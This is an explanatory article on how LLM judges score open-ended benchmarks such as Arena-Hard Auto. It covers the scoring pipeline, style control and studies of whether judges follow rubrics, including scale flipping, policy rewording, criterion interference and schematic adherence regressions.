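# Reliability of benchmarks scored by LLM judges: rubric adherence, unexplained variance and factor collapse

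## What is a benchmark scored by an LLM judge, and how does Arena-Hard Auto work?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Many benchmarks consist of questions with one right answer, which a short program can mark. Others consist of open-ended requests with no answer key, such as designing a piece of software or writing a story. Researchers often score these with an LLM judge, which is a large language model prompted to grade or compare other models' answers. Arena-Hard Auto, which a group at UC Berkeley released in April 2024, is a popular benchmark of this kind, and several studies of how judges behave use its questions.

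Benchmarks use a model as the grader mainly to save money. Li, Chiang and colleagues, who describe Arena-Hard Auto in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), call expert grading ideal but too costly and slow. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, collects many votes from the public instead, but its ranking uses more than 10,000 prompts per model. A full run of Arena-Hard Auto costs about $20 per model.

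LLM judges work in two formats. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer at a time. On MT-Bench, an older benchmark of 80 multi-turn conversations, GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10, according to *JudgeArena* (2026), which presents a software framework for rerunning such benchmarks. In pairwise comparison, the judge is given two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. This avoids the need to apply one scale consistently across hundreds of unrelated prompts, but the result then depends on the opponent. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) points out that preferences between texts need not be transitive. A judge may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, in which case no single ranking fits its choices.

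### Rubrics, variance and the two meanings of "trustworthy"

The rubric is the set of written criteria and instructions that the judge must apply. A criterion is a quality listed in the rubric, such as correctness or style. A criterion score is the judge's rating on that quality, and the overall verdict is the judge's final decision on the answer or pair of answers. Arena-Hard Auto's rubric lists criteria but does not require criterion scores.

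Variance measures how far a set of numbers spreads around its mean, and is calculated as the average squared distance from that mean. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, on a scale from −1 (one falls exactly as the other rises) to 1. Pearson correlation measures how close the paired numbers lie to a straight line, while Spearman correlation uses only their rank order.

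R² is the share of variance that a prediction accounts for. Suppose a regression, which is a formula fitted to data, predicts each overall verdict $o_i$ from the judge's criterion scores. Write $\hat{o}_i$ for the predicted verdict and $\bar{o}$ for the mean verdict. Then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

Suppose a judge gives four comparisons correctness scores of 2, 2, 4 and 4 on a five-point scale and overall verdicts of 1, 3, 3 and 5. The best straight-line prediction of the verdicts from the correctness scores is 2, 2, 4 and 4. The squared errors of that prediction add up to 4, and the squared distances of the verdicts from their mean add up to 8, so R² is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. Correctness therefore explains half the variance in the verdicts, but only in the sense of predicting it. R² would be the same if the judge had reached each verdict first and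 then picked a correctness score to fit it.

A benchmark is reliable if it gives the same result again under the same conditions, and valid if it measures what it claims to measure. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare the same two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts several times, with nothing changed between runs. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of prompts from one run to another. Whether this judge counts as reliable therefore depends on whether one needs the overall score or the individual verdicts.

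Yorke also tried instructions that put accuracy first and told the judge to output only its verdict label. This judge was much more reliable, with just 2.0% of outcomes changing on a rerun, but it called about half of the prompts ties. Yorke had correct answers to check it against for only four prompts. Reliability alone doesn't show that a judge is useful, because a judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly reliable.

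### One prompt from start to finish

To build Arena-Hard Auto, Li and colleagues started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six qualities and topics whose prompts averaged fewer than five. They then took two prompts from each of 250 randomly chosen topics, for a total of 500. The judge does not use the seven qualities to grade answers.

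Li and colleagues print one judgment in full. The prompt asks for a folk-style melody in ABC notation, a plain-text format for music, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo each supplied one. The benchmark's first version compares every candidate with the same baseline, GPT-4-0314 (the March 2023 release of GPT-4), so the example can be read as a comparison of a candidate, GPT-3.5-Turbo, with that baseline.

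The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, here a tune in D major. It then compares both answers with its own, looks for mistakes, and considers whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise, whether creativity matters for the task, and whether important information is missing. It ends with one of five labels:

- A>>B: assistant A is significantly better
- A>B: assistant A is slightly better
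- A=B: tie
- B>A: assistant B is slightly better
- B>>A: assistant B is significantly better

In the folk-tune example, GPT-4's answer was in position A, and the judge chose A>B, saying that GPT-4's tune had a more traditional two-part structure. Both tunes are marked 4/4, which calls for four beats in a bar, but GPT-4's bars have two beats and GPT-3.5-Turbo's have three. The judge reported no significant mistakes in either tune, although its instructions require it to identify and correct them. One example cannot show how often the judge misses such errors.

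Judges may favour whichever answer comes first, so the benchmark runs every comparison twice with the positions swapped, which makes 1,000 judgments for each candidate. The scoring then converts the labels into wins. According to Yorke, "significantly better" gives the preferred answer three wins, "slightly better" gives it one, and a tie gives each side half a win. In the folk tunes example, the first judgment was A>B, with the baseline in position A. If the second judgment, with GPT-3.5-Turbo in position A, were B>>A, the baseline would get 1 + 3 = 4 wins from this prompt and the candidate none. If the judge instead chose A>B again because it preferred the first position, each side would get one win and the bias would cancel out.

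The wins feed into a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning paired comparisons into a ranking. It gives each model $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and assumes that the probability of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

A logistic regression finds the strengths that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. The last step converts each strength back into a win rate against the baseline, which is the aggregate score on the leaderboard. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calls this procedure an ELO transformation, after the chess rating system.

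Every comparison is against the baseline, so without further adjustments the fit just reproduces the candidate's share of the weighted wins. A candidate with 60% of them gets a strength ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 above the baseline's, which converts back into a score of 60. This "win rate" can differ a good deal from the share of judgments won. A candidate that won 600 judgments slightly and lost 400 strongly would have 600 weighted wins against 1,200 weighted losses, and a score of 33. Li and colleagues chose this weighting because heavier penalties for big losses help to tell models apart.

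The benchmark reports each score with an interval computed by bootstrapping. It draws a new sample from the recorded judgments, allowing repeats, and refits the model to that sample. It does this 100 times, and the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the resulting scores. Claude 3 Opus, for instance, scored 60.4, with an interval of 2.5 points either way. The baseline scores 50.0 by definition and has no interval.

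The confidence interval accounts for which judgments are sampled but not for the choice of judge, which can change a score far more. In *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which announced the benchmark, Li, Chiang and colleagues replaced GPT-4-Turbo as judge with Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Sonnet's score rose from 46.8 to 63.6, although its interval extended only about two points either way.

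The published evidence for Arena-Hard Auto's validity is its agreement with human votes. Across twenty models, its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 93.2%, and 98.6% when Li and colleagues adjusted both rankings for style. This is decent evidence that the scores track what voters prefer on average. However, the twenty models vary widely in ability, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4-Turbo, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. A ranking can also agree with voters without the judge having followed its rubric on any particular prompt.

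### Version 2.0 and use in 2026

The original release, version 0.1, uses GPT-4-1106-preview, a GPT-4-Turbo model, as its judge. Version 2.0 has 750 prompts. By Yorke's count, the 500 "hard" prompts consist of 253 on coding and 247 on mathematics, and the other 250 ask for creative writing. The baseline is OpenAI's o3-mini for the hard prompts and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. The code uses GPT-4.1 as the judge by default, but the official leaderboard uses Gemini 2.5, so two papers that report "Arena-Hard v2.0" scores may have used different judges.

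The official configuration of version 2.0 also includes style control, which the 2024 paper had introduced as an option. It adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j + z \cdot \gamma)}}$$

Here $z$ lists the relative differences between the two answers in length and in the density of headers, bold text and lists, and $\gamma$ holds the weight of each. For length, the formula divides the difference in tokens (word pieces) by their sum, so 20 against 40 tokens counts for much more than 500 against 520. The fit estimates $\gamma$ from the judge's verdicts, and $\beta$ then represents a model's strength with style held equal.

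Li and colleagues tested this by telling Llama 3.1 70B to answer in as much detail as possible. Its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5 without style control, but fell from 41.7 to 39.8 with it. Some of the gain without style control may have been deserved, because more detailed answers may also be more helpful, as the 2024 announcement acknowledges. A regression on length cannot separate the effect of detail from that of helpfulness.

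The benchmark was still in use in late 2026, although LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, dates the last update of the data to May 2025. In March 2026, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used version 2.0 to evaluate newly trained models, and in October *RSI Arena* (2026) reported version 2.0 scores between 0.6 and 12.0 for twelve models. Stronger models now beat the fixed baseline easily; o3, a model from April 2025, scores 86.8 on the hard prompts.

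### The official prompt and the five-criterion prompt

The official judge prompt names several qualities, but the judge gives only an overall verdict, not a score for each quality. Yorke reprints the same wording as the default for the hard prompts of version 2.0. The five separately scored criteria in research on Arena-Hard Auto come from a modified prompt. Feuer and colleagues introduced such scores in 2024 to find out which qualities drive a judge's preferences. Two of them co-wrote the 2025 paper, which uses the prompt summarised here.

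| | Official prompt | Five-criterion prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own answer | Judge writes one first | Judge must not write one |
| Qualities named | Helpfulness, relevance, conciseness, creativity, missing information | Correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness, style |
| Criterion scores | None | Five, each on the scale from A>>B to B>>A |
| Weighting | No instruction | Judge considers how to weight the criteria for the task |
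| Doubtful cases | No instruction | Judge chooses a tie |
| Output | One label | Six labels in a single response |

The five-criterion prompt defines each criterion in a few sentences. Correctness means being factually accurate and following every instruction in the user's prompt, including those on style and formatting. Completeness means giving the intended audience everything it needs to understand the answer. Safety means responding only to the safe parts of a request, and conciseness means leaving out needless detail. Style means varied vocabulary, creativity and a friendly tone. The prompt tells the judge not to mix criteria, but it also links some of them by saying that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness.

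Feuer and colleagues' 2025 analysis also used different judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B), none of which is the default in either version of the benchmark. Their findings concern the five-criterion prompt, run with those judges on Arena-Hard's questions. Nobody can repeat the calculation on an official run, because official runs produce no criterion scores from which to predict the verdict.

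## Do judges apply a rubric's criteria as written?

A judge can depart from its rubric in three ways. First, it can misread a criterion. In an example from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an English answer on a criterion that required Chinese, because English matched the user's prompt. Second, a judge can let criteria affect one another, so that an answer's correctness score depends on whether the judge also scores style in the same call. Third, it can reach an overall verdict that doesn't follow from its criterion scores, such as preferring answer B after scoring A higher on every criterion.

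Schematic adherence is the share of variance in a judge's overall verdicts that its criterion scores explain. It measures whether verdicts follow from the scores, not whether the scores are accurate. A judge that mistook length for correctness, and based every verdict on the resulting scores, would have perfect schematic adherence.

Researchers test for misreading and interference by keeping the answer fixed and changing something in the rubric that shouldn't matter. If the score changes, the judge was responding to something other than the answer and the criterion. But scores also vary between identical runs, as in Yorke's reruns, so the experiment has to subtract that variation. Even then, passing is weak evidence that a judge applies the criterion as written, because a judge that misreads it the same way every time will also pass.

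### Flipping the numbers on the scale

Reversing a rubric's numbers can test whether a judge follows its descriptions. Suppose a judge rates a summary's coherence as 4 on a scale where 5 is "excellent", 4 is "good", 3 is "fair", 2 is "poor" and 1 is "very poor". Reversing the numbers makes 1 "excellent" and 5 "very poor". A judge that follows the descriptions still rates the summary "good", which is now a 2, while a judge that relies on the numbers gives it a 4 again, which now means "poor". Subtracting the new scores from 6 converts them to the original scale, where the first judge's score is still 4 and the second's has dropped to 2. The test can't distinguish the two judges on a "fair" summary, which gets a 3 either way.

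Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, ran this test with seven judges on five datasets, which makes 35 combinations. Each judge scored the answers once on the normal scale, once on the flipped scale, and once more on the normal scale to measure rerun noise. It handled one criterion per call, so other criteria couldn't interfere. The result is a deficit:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{rerun}} - A_{\text{flip}}$$

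Here $A_{\text{rerun}}$ is the share of scores that are identical in the two normal runs, and $A_{\text{flip}}$ is the share that are identical in the normal run and the flipped run after conversion. The table gives the deficits in percentage points.

| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 17 | 12 | 33 | 14 | 22 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 8 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 8 |
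| Qwen3.5-122B | 5 | 6 | 15 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 25 | 24 | 27 | 16 | 7 |
| gpt-5-mini | 4 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| gpt-5.4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 2 |

The deficit is positive in 34 of the 35 combinations. In 30 of them, it exceeds 2 points, the margin that Kim and colleagues treat as meaningful. About half of the deficits are below 7 points. MT-Bench uses a ten-point scale, on which exact agreement is harder, so its column isn't comparable with the others.

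Subtracting rerun noise greatly changes how the judges compare. On SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries, Gemma-4-31B and gpt-5.4 both kept 81% to 82% of their scores when the scale was flipped. But Gemma repeats 98% of its scores on an ordinary rerun, and gpt-5.4 only 86%. Beyond rerun noise, flipping the scale therefore lowered agreement by 17 points for Gemma and only 4 for gpt-5.4.

The deficit counts a change from 4 to 3 the same as a change from 5 to 1, so it shows how often scores change but not by how much. Some of it could also come from judges scoring less consistently on an unfamiliar scale. Kim and colleagues checked this for gpt-4o-mini on part of SummEval by running the flipped scale twice. The two flipped runs agreed on 87% of scores and the two normal runs on 90%, but a normal and a flipped run agreed on only 65%. Inconsistency between runs explains little of that gap, so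 this judge seems to rely on the numbers themselves.

The effect on rankings is much smaller. On SummEval, flipping the scale lowered the correlation between rankings of the summarisation systems by at most 0.03 beyond rerun noise for six of the seven judges, and by 0.09 for gpt-4o-mini. On BiGGen-Bench, the top system changed for two judges, but that comparison covers only four systems.

Averaging scores from both directions, normal and flipped, usually improves agreement with human labels over a single run. Much of this gain seems to come from averaging any two runs. In 20 comparisons, the average of one normal and one flipped run never clearly beat both the average of two normal runs and the average of two flipped runs.

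### Rewording a safety policy

Changes of wording have smaller effects. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had judges label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe under a written policy. They rewrote the policy by changing its sentence structure, swapping in synonyms, or moving its exceptions to a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the policy's meaning. The judges were four small models and one frontier model, GPT-5.6-sol, with 200 to 500 records each from two agent-safety benchmarks, ASSEBench and R-Judge. They also ran each judge three times with the original policy to measure how often verdicts flip on a rerun.

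Beyond that rate, the rewrites flipped 1.1% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts (within the margin of error), 3.5% of DeepSeek-V3.2's, 3.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 7.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Among the last three judges, the largest effect of any one kind of rewrite was 10.4%, from altering the sentence structure of Gemini 3 Flash's policy. Moving the exceptions flipped 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts. Reruns flipped 6.3% of GPT-5.6-sol's verdicts, and the rewrites flipped no more than that.

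Weng and colleagues also switched from a strict policy to a lenient one, which should change verdicts. This flipped 32% to 71% of them, almost all from unsafe to safe. These results suggest that the judges respond mostly to what the policy means, though a few percent of their verdicts depend on its phrasing. The paper instead describes judges as reacting to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength.

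### Predicting the verdict without the answer

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram et al., 2026) tests how well a classifier can predict an LLM judge's verdicts from the rubric text alone. Its main data come from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which clinicians wrote specific criteria. Four small models answered, and Qwen2.5-7B judged whether each answer met each criterion. The researchers then trained the classifier to predict those verdicts from the text of the criteria, without the conversation or the answer.

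On criteria outside its training data, the classifier's balanced accuracy was 80% to 88%, depending on which model wrote the answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on met criteria and accuracy on unmet criteria, so always guessing the more common verdict would score 50%. In raw accuracy, the classifier did worse than this strategy for two of the four models (83% against 89% for Gemma, and 84% against 88% for LLaMA).

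Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Few answers from a small model will name the exact starting dose of a second-line drug, while most will suggest seeing a doctor. This predictability therefore doesn't show that the judge ignores the answer.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore tried two more direct tests. In one, another model wrote an answer that met a criterion and an answer that violated it. The judge got both right in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, and got both wrong in 17.8%. In the other, they kept the answer fixed and replaced the criterion with its opposite. The judge reversed its verdict for 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of LLaMA's.

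The second test may make the judge look worse than it is. In most of the failures, the judge marked both the criterion and its opposite as unmet, which can be correct. For example, an answer that never mentions antibiotics meets neither "recommends antibiotics" nor "advises against antibiotics". The researchers inspected the reversed criteria by hand, but they don't report how often verdicts change when the same test is rerun, even though they ran their models at a setting that makes outputs vary. The experiment is decent evidence that Qwen2.5-7B is bad at checking medical criteria, but weak evidence about stronger judges.

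### Which criteria do judges apply consistently?

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, compared six safety-related criteria. Six judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, gave a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion for 300 answers that gave advice or made decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and 56 answers to requests about violence and other overt harms. The researchers kept the rubric fixed but translated the answers from English into five languages and paraphrased some of them.

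The table shows how well the six judges agreed with one another on the English answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Criterion | Advice and decisions | Violence and other overt harms |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Helpfulness | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Safety | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Warnings | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Explanation | 0.54 | 0.52 |
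| Cultural sensitivity | 0.19 | 0.03 |

Judges agree well on whether an answer refuses a violent request, since a refusal is easy to see in the text. They agree no more than chance would predict on whether financial advice is safe, even though their raw agreement is 74%. Most judges called nearly all of this advice safe, while Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of it unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The rubric evidently left the meaning of "safe" open to interpretation.

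Individual judges also interpreted criteria differently between languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the Hindi version of one answer unsafe for lacking warnings, but marked the English original safe although it lacked them too. It sometimes took "explanation" to mean giving reasons and sometimes giving supporting evidence. On violent requests, each judge assessed refusals consistently across languages, with alphas from 0.86 to 0.99, but alphas for cultural sensitivity ranged from 0.02 to 0.80.

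Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't subtract the variation that comes from rerunning the judge on the same text, so some of this inconsistency would probably appear without any translation. The paraphrases are even harder to interpret because some were meant to make the answer more cautious or more enthusiastic, and a more cautious answer may deserve a different verdict on warnings.

Flipping the scale produced a partly similar pattern. Six of the seven judges were steadiest on consistency, which asks whether the source document supports a summary's claims, and least steady on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges do better when they can check an answer against something external. This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit their BiGGen-Bench results, where judges were fairly steady on reasoning, which requires open-ended judgment, and unsteady on safety, which has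 quite explicit criteria.

### Criteria that affect one another

Judging all criteria in one call takes less compute than judging each separately, but the scores can then influence one another. Researchers at Peking University and Tencent measured this in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026). They had a judge score an answer on one criterion alone, then on the same criterion alongside the answer's other criteria. They also shuffled the criteria and added irrelevant ones from other conversations. The judges were Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. The researchers used HealthBench, ResearchQA (scientific questions with several criteria each) and FLASK (general tasks with three criteria each).

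Qwen3-32B scored 89% of criteria in HealthBench, 72% in ResearchQA and 70% in FLASK the same way whether it judged them one at a time or together. Random variation between runs explains little of the disagreement, since every judge gave the same score at least 98% of the time when only the random seed changed.

The researchers emphasise that only 36% of HealthBench answers kept all their verdicts, but this adds little to the per-criterion figure. If an answer has ten criteria and each verdict has an 89% chance of staying the same, all ten will stay the same only about 30% of the time. The 36% also comes from a small test set, in which 18 of 50 conversations kept all their verdicts.

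In one FLASK example of interference, the task was to fill in a blank about managing ethical issues in companies, and the answer was "business ethics management", with no citation. When Qwen3-14B judged each criterion alone, it gave 3 out of 5 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability. Its stated reason for the factuality score was that the concept was accurate but the term lacked support. When it judged all three together, comprehension rose to 4 and factuality fell to 2, with the stated reason that the answer offered no evidence at all. The total stayed at 10, which hid both changes.

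Scoring more criteria together can make interference worse. On ResearchQA, the average gap between Qwen3-32B's separate and joint scores grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. On HealthBench, where verdicts are yes or no, agreement between its separate and joint verdicts barely changed, from 90% with two criteria to 88% with eight.

Part of the effect may be general sensitivity to the prompt. The judges always chose the most probable next word, which keeps reruns nearly identical. A borderline verdict could therefore look stable on reruns and still flip after any small change to the prompt, even one that didn't involve another criterion.

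The researchers' remedy, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), trains a judge to score criteria together as it would score them alone. Each training step works as follows:

1. The judge writes an evaluation that covers all the criteria.
2. A program splits the evaluation into one passage of analysis per criterion.
3. A second copy of the model, whose weights slowly follow the judge's, sees each passage with only its own criterion and computes how probable each word is.
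4. Training moves the judge's word probabilities towards those of the second copy.

Another part of the training preserves the format and verdict labels. Without it, the model soon stopped producing usable evaluations. The method needs no human labels.

SARA raised Qwen3-8B's agreement between separate and joint scores on ResearchQA from 77% to 91%. Some of the benefit carried over to other data. Training Qwen3-14B on ResearchQA raised its agreement on FLASK from 72% to 82%, but Qwen3-32B didn't improve on HealthBench. The gains were also smaller in a mode where the model reasons at length before answering. For Qwen3-14B on ResearchQA, agreement rose by 5 points in that mode and by 13 points without it.

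SARA makes joint scores more like separate ones, which helps only if the separate scores are better. On HealthBench, the untrained Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 77% of the time when it judged criteria together and 73% when it judged them separately. Training lowered its joint agreement to 73%. The other three models' joint agreement with GPT-4.1 rose by at most 3 points.

Comparisons with human labels are mixed too. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with human preferences on five criteria. Splitting the criteria into separate calls made little difference on average when judges gave only verdicts, but it made all twelve worse at matching the human preferences when they also had to give reasons. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, GPT-4o did worse on every measure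 when it judged all criteria in one pass. The paper's explanation is that a judge writing several verdicts in a row tends to favour the same answer each time.

In their Arena-Hard Auto research, Feuer and colleagues used a five-criterion prompt that has the judge give all its labels in a single response, so interference could make those labels more alike than they would be in separate calls. One possible form of interference is halo, in which a general impression of an answer affects the scores on separate criteria.

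### Do stronger judges follow rubrics better?

The best recent judges seem less sensitive to irrelevant changes, but larger models aren't always steadier. Rewording had no effect on GPT-5.6-sol beyond rerun noise, and gpt-5.4 had a smaller deficit than gpt-4o-mini on all five scale-reversal datasets. But Qwen3.5-122B had a larger deficit than Qwen3.5-27B on four of the five. Larger Qwen3 models were less affected by interference on HealthBench but more affected on ResearchQA.

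*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) measured another irrelevant influence, judges' tendency to favour a score because of its position in the rubric's list. This bias was weaker in the larger gpt-oss model (0.15 at 120 billion parameters, against 0.40 at 20 billion) but stronger in the larger Gemma 3 model (0.72 at 27 billion, against 0.52 at 12 billion).

A judge can also be consistent and still disagree with people about what a criterion requires. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges with human ratings on samples from seven benchmarks. The judges were three cheaper LLMs from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, a more expensive one from each company, and classifiers that output only probabilities. The LLMs, including the more expensive ones, repeated most of the classifiers' confident errors. Judging whole rubrics instead of one criterion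 at a time didn't change the main findings.

The gap with human raters was widest on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners. The three cheaper judges matched the human score on 14% to 30% of ratings, while individual raters matched the average of their colleagues on 51%. All three judges were harsher on average than the human raters on six of the seven sets with graded scales. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that raters may share conventions about strictness that the rubric doesn't mention. The raters also worked from each benchmark's own instructions, while the judges read rubrics that the researchers had written. Some apparent misreadings may therefore be correct readings of an incomplete rubric, a problem that a more capable judge couldn't fix.

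## How much of a verdict do the judge's own criterion scores explain?

In 2025, Feuer and colleagues measured schematic adherence for four judges on Arena-Hard Auto's questions, using the five-criterion prompt. The judges' criterion scores explained between 10% and 74% of the variance in their overall verdicts. The figure was highest for GPT-4o-mini and lowest for a small DeepSeek model with its reasoning switched off.

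### Calculating schematic adherence

Suppose a judge compares five pairs of answers. Its correctness scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and its overall verdicts are 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. Both sets of numbers have a mean of 3. To find the slope of the best-fitting line, multiply each correctness score's distance from the mean by the matching verdict's distance, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared distances of the correctness scores:

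$$\text{slope} = \frac{(-2)(-1) + (-1)(-2) + (0)(0) + (1)(2) + (2)(1)}{4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4} = \frac{8}{10} = 0.8$$

The line passes through the two means, so the predicted verdict is 0.6 + 0.8 × correctness.

| Correctness score | Overall verdict | Predicted verdict | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.8 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.6 | 0.36 |

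The squared errors add up to 3.6, and the squared distances of the verdicts from their mean add up to 10. R² is therefore 1 − 3.6/10 = 0.64, which leaves 36% of the variance unexplained.

The real calculation works the same way with five criterion scores instead of one. Feuer and colleagues convert each label, from A>>B to B>>A, into a number from 1 to 5 and fit two models. The first is linear:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

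Here $o_i$ is the overall verdict in comparison $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$, and $k$ is the number of criteria. The regression chooses the constant $\beta_0$ and the weights $\beta_j$ that make the squared errors $\varepsilon_i^2$ add up to as little as possible. The second model adds the square of each score and the product of each pair of scores:

$$o_i = L_i + \sum_{j \le \ell} \gamma_{j\ell}\, f_{ij} f_{i\ell} + \varepsilon_i$$

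Here $L_i$ stands for the constant and the weighted scores of the linear model, with their values fitted afresh, and $\gamma_{j\ell}$ is the weight of each added term. Where $j = \ell$, the term is a square. With five criteria, there are five squares and ten products. A square lets a step at one end of the scale count for more than a step at the other end. A product lets the weight of one criterion depend on the score for another, so that style could matter more when answer B is more correct. Schematic adherence is the larger of the two R² values:

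$$R^2_{\text{schematic}} = \max(R^2_{\text{linear}}, R^2_{\text{polynomial}})$$

The polynomial model contains every term of the linear one, so it always fits the same data at least as well. In practice, schematic adherence is therefore always the polynomial R².

Feuer and colleagues introduce schematic adherence by saying that a judge should prefer model A to model B if and only if A Pareto-dominates B, meaning A is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The regression is more permissive in one way because it accepts negative weights, so a judge that always preferred the less correct answer could have perfect schematic adherence.

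The calculation is also too strict in one respect, because some simple rules fit neither model. Suppose a judge scores only correctness and style, and each score can be "A is better" (−1), "tie" (0) or "B is better" (+1). All nine combinations are equally common. The judge always prefers the more correct answer and uses style only to break ties. Its scores fully determine its verdicts, yet the linear model explains only 83% of the variance in those verdicts.

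The polynomial model explains no more than that. If the two answers swap places, this judge's scores and verdict all change sign, but squares and products of two scores stay the same. These terms therefore can't help predict the verdict unless the data are lopsided, for instance because the baseline usually wins, and then they can help a little. A small gain from the polynomial model is therefore weak evidence that a judge isn't following a more complicated rule.

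### Judges and settings

The four judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-Turbo from OpenAI, Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B, and a model that the 2025 paper calls DeepSeek-R1-32B. DeepSeek trained this last model on the outputs of its well-known R1, which is much larger at 671 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the full R1. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) use the clearer name DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*.

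Feuer and colleagues varied the models under comparison, the baseline, and whether the judge reasoned before answering. There were five main settings:

| Setting | Models compared | Baseline | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V1 | GPT-4-0314 | Off |
| 2 | V2 | GPT-4-0314 | Off |
| 3 | V2 | GPT-4-0314 | On |
| 4 | V3 | GPT-4-0314 | Off |
| 5 | V3 | GPT-4o-mini | On |

Set V1 has twelve models, mostly variants of Llama 3 8B. They range from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. V2 has ten newer models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 beta and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. V3 combines eight models of about 7 billion parameters with four from V1. Settings 2 and 3 are the only two that differ just in reasoning.

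When the program that reads the judges' responses can't find a label, it records a tie. This happened for 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's scores. For the DeepSeek model, the rate was 13% to 21% with reasoning off, and 8% and 40% in the two settings with reasoning on. GPT-3.5-Turbo had a narrower problem, with a third of its safety scores missing, often because it wrote "N/A".

### Results

| Judge | Linear R² | Polynomial R² | Unexplained variance |
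|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B (distilled), reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B (distilled), no reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

On models' final benchmark scores, rather than individual verdicts, the linear R² is 0.998.

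The square root of the unexplained share is the typical error when predicting verdicts from the criterion scores, as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average verdict. It is 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini, so using its criterion scores cuts the typical error roughly in half. For the DeepSeek model without reasoning it is about 0.94, so even all five criterion scores together barely help predict its verdict.

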